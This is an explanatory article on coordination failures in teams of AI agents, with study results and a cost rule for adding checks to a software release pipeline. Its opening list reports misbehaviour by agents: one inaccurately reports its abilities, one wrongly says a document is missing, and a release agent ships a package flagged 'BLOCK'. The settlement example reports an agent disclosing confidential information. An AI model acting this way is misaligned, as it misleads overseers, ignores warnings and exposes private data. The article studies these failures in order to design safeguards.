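The 20 tokens for reconstruction assume that the receiving agent notices what is missing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes many cases where it didn't. From more than 2,500 runs of agents with private files and separate principals, its taxonomy distinguishes 20 kinds of failure. They include:

- Not asking. Agents could look up their peers in a directory, but mostly contacted them only if the task named a document that a peer held.
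- Reporting a document as missing when a peer has it. An agent working on an antitrust case stated that nobody had provided an expert's report. Another agent had the report, and the first had never contacted it.
- Finishing before the answers arrive. This became more common as teams grew.
- Misjudging one's own abilities. An agent whose browser tool was off reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When other agents accept a report like this, nobody tries again.
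- Warning without authority. A security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", and the release engineer's agent shipped it anyway.

The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about files and systems without checking them. Checks happened when the process enforced them, for example when an automatic comparison rejected a result that differed too much from the reference.

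Privacy can therefore help keep an error in one agent's files from spreading, but it can also make the error harder to notice if it does spread. The final result may not reveal the problem either. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents reached a settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, even though one had disclosed confidential information to the other.

These cases don't show how much private state impairs coordination on average. The researchers relied heavily on automated tagging and report only which failures occur, not how often. In the one group of tasks used to compare central coordination with separate agents, neither did consistently better.

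### One agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the cost more directly. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The results for Anthropic's Claude models in three of the four settings were as follows.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
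| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a token budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic visits (share handled correctly) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the teams did.

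The code-merging setting is the closest to the release team. Four users each wanted a bug fix merged before a release, but their agents shared one or two test machines and couldn't finish everything in time. The coordinator merged the more valuable fix first in 97% to 100% of pairs. The teams, in which nobody was responsible for deciding which fixes mattered most, did so in only 19% to 49%.

Both models rose to 97%, above the coordinator, after three changes: adding a lead, telling every agent the release manager's priorities, and dropping the least important fix at the start. The test was small, with five runs in each of three scenarios. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead once they knew the priorities, which suggests that the lack of this information had mattered more than the lack of a lead.

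More messaging did not reliably fix coordination problems. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another handled 81% of cases correctly, compared with 70% for agents that could also send messages. Missing information was not always the cause of failure either. In 80% of the cases where a patient's information arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clearer instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the team's result from 71% to 95%.

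The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason, as the agent placing the order often had not read the special request yet. The request was sent to that agent in at least 94% of runs, but was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a guard that blocked the order while the agent had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of reruns with the guard honored the request, compared with 46% without it. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference (47%).

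The researchers designed these scenarios so that users would compete. A coordinator isn't always possible, because users may not want one agent to read everything. The release team works for one company, so it should have less conflict, but it could still install a change before reading a warning from the tester.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is also a form of coordination, with costs of its own. The earlier calculation for testing a checker used b for the share of work that is bad, s for the share of bad work that triggers an alarm, and f for the share of good work that does. Three amounts of money are enough to turn this into a rule:

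- L is the loss avoided by stopping one piece of bad work, after paying for the repair.
- c is the cost of running the check once, including tokens and delay. Message screening, for example, can multiply a team's token use.
- F is the cost of one false alarm, such as an engineer's time.

On average, each run of the check prevents a loss of b · s · L. It costs c to run and (1 − b) · f · F in false alarms. The check is worth adding if

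b · s · L > c + (1 − b) · f · F

Solving for b gives the lowest error rate at which the check pays:

b > (c + f · F) / (s · L + f · F)

Suppose 5% of the release team's changes are bad and each bad release costs $10,000. A check costs $20 to run, catches 80% of bad changes, and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones, at $200 per false alarm. On average, it prevents $400 in losses per change (0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000) and costs $29.50, including $9.50 for false alarms. With the other numbers unchanged, the check would pay for itself even if only 0.4% of changes were bad.

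Now suppose the team adds another check with the same accuracy and price, which runs only on changes that the existing check has passed. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the formula for two correlated checks implies that the new one catches an extra share of bad work equal to

(1 − ρ) · s(1 − s)

When s is 80%, this is 16% of bad work if the checks are independent and 0% if they always miss the same cases. The table assumes the checks' false alarms are as correlated as their misses. The two higher values of ρ come from Chen, who measured 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

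| Correlation between the checks | Extra loss prevented per release | Cost of the extra check | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $80 | $27 | +$53 |
| 0.42 | $46 | $23 | +$23 |
| 0.80 | $16 | $20 | −$4 |

The extra check costs more than it saves once the correlation exceeds about 0.74. In this example, adding another run of the same model therefore loses money, while adding a different model brings a modest return. The existing check was worth about $370 per release, far more than either.

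These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends most on L. If a mistake costs only $100 because someone can easily correct it, even the first check prevents $4 of losses and isn't worth its $29.50 cost. That is a reason to check releases more thoroughly than internal drafts. The rule also uses averages, so a company that could not survive one very bad release should set L well above the expected cost. The value of s should count only the bad work that the check stops. A warning that the release agent can ignore, like the security agent's "BLOCK", may have an s close to zero.

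### What the release team should share, separate and check

The engineers could first ask whether they need all five agents. If the planner and the coders use the same model and have the same permissions, one agent could probably do their work with fewer handoffs. Two coders make sense if they can work on the date handling and the reminder schedule in parallel, but they have to agree on how the parts fit together. The case for keeping the tester and the release agent separate is stronger, because the tester needs its own evidence and only the release agent should be able to change production.

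| Item | Who should have it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original request and its priorities | Every agent | Each can tell what matters without relying on the planner's summary |
| The production package list | Every agent, read-only | A current fact replaces a copied one |
| Open questions and unread warnings | Every agent | A script can block the release until the release agent has read them |
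| The interface between the two coders' halves | Both coders and the tester | The halves have to work together |
| The planner's technical notes | The planner and the coders | The tester should not build its machine from them |
| Permission to install | The release agent | A mistaken coder can't bypass the tests |

If every agent gets the same package list, an error in it would reach all of them, so it becomes more important to compare the list with a second source.

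The break-even rule is more useful when the engineers apply it to each kind of error separately. Suppose four fifths of the 5% of changes that are bad contain coding mistakes, and the other fifth rely on a wrong local fact, such as a library version. A tester that builds its machine from the plan might catch all the coding mistakes and none of the wrong facts, which gives the 80% in the example. A second tester that reads the same plan would catch no additional errors.

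A script that compares the plan with the package list could catch the wrong versions for a few cents. If it caught every wrong local fact, it would prevent an average loss of $100 per release. It should run before the coders start, so that they don't write code for version 2. The tester should still build its machine from the production list, since a coder might introduce a wrong version later. The trial invoice with an ambiguous date should come just before release. If any of these checks fails or doesn't run, the release should stop without waiting for an agent to decide.
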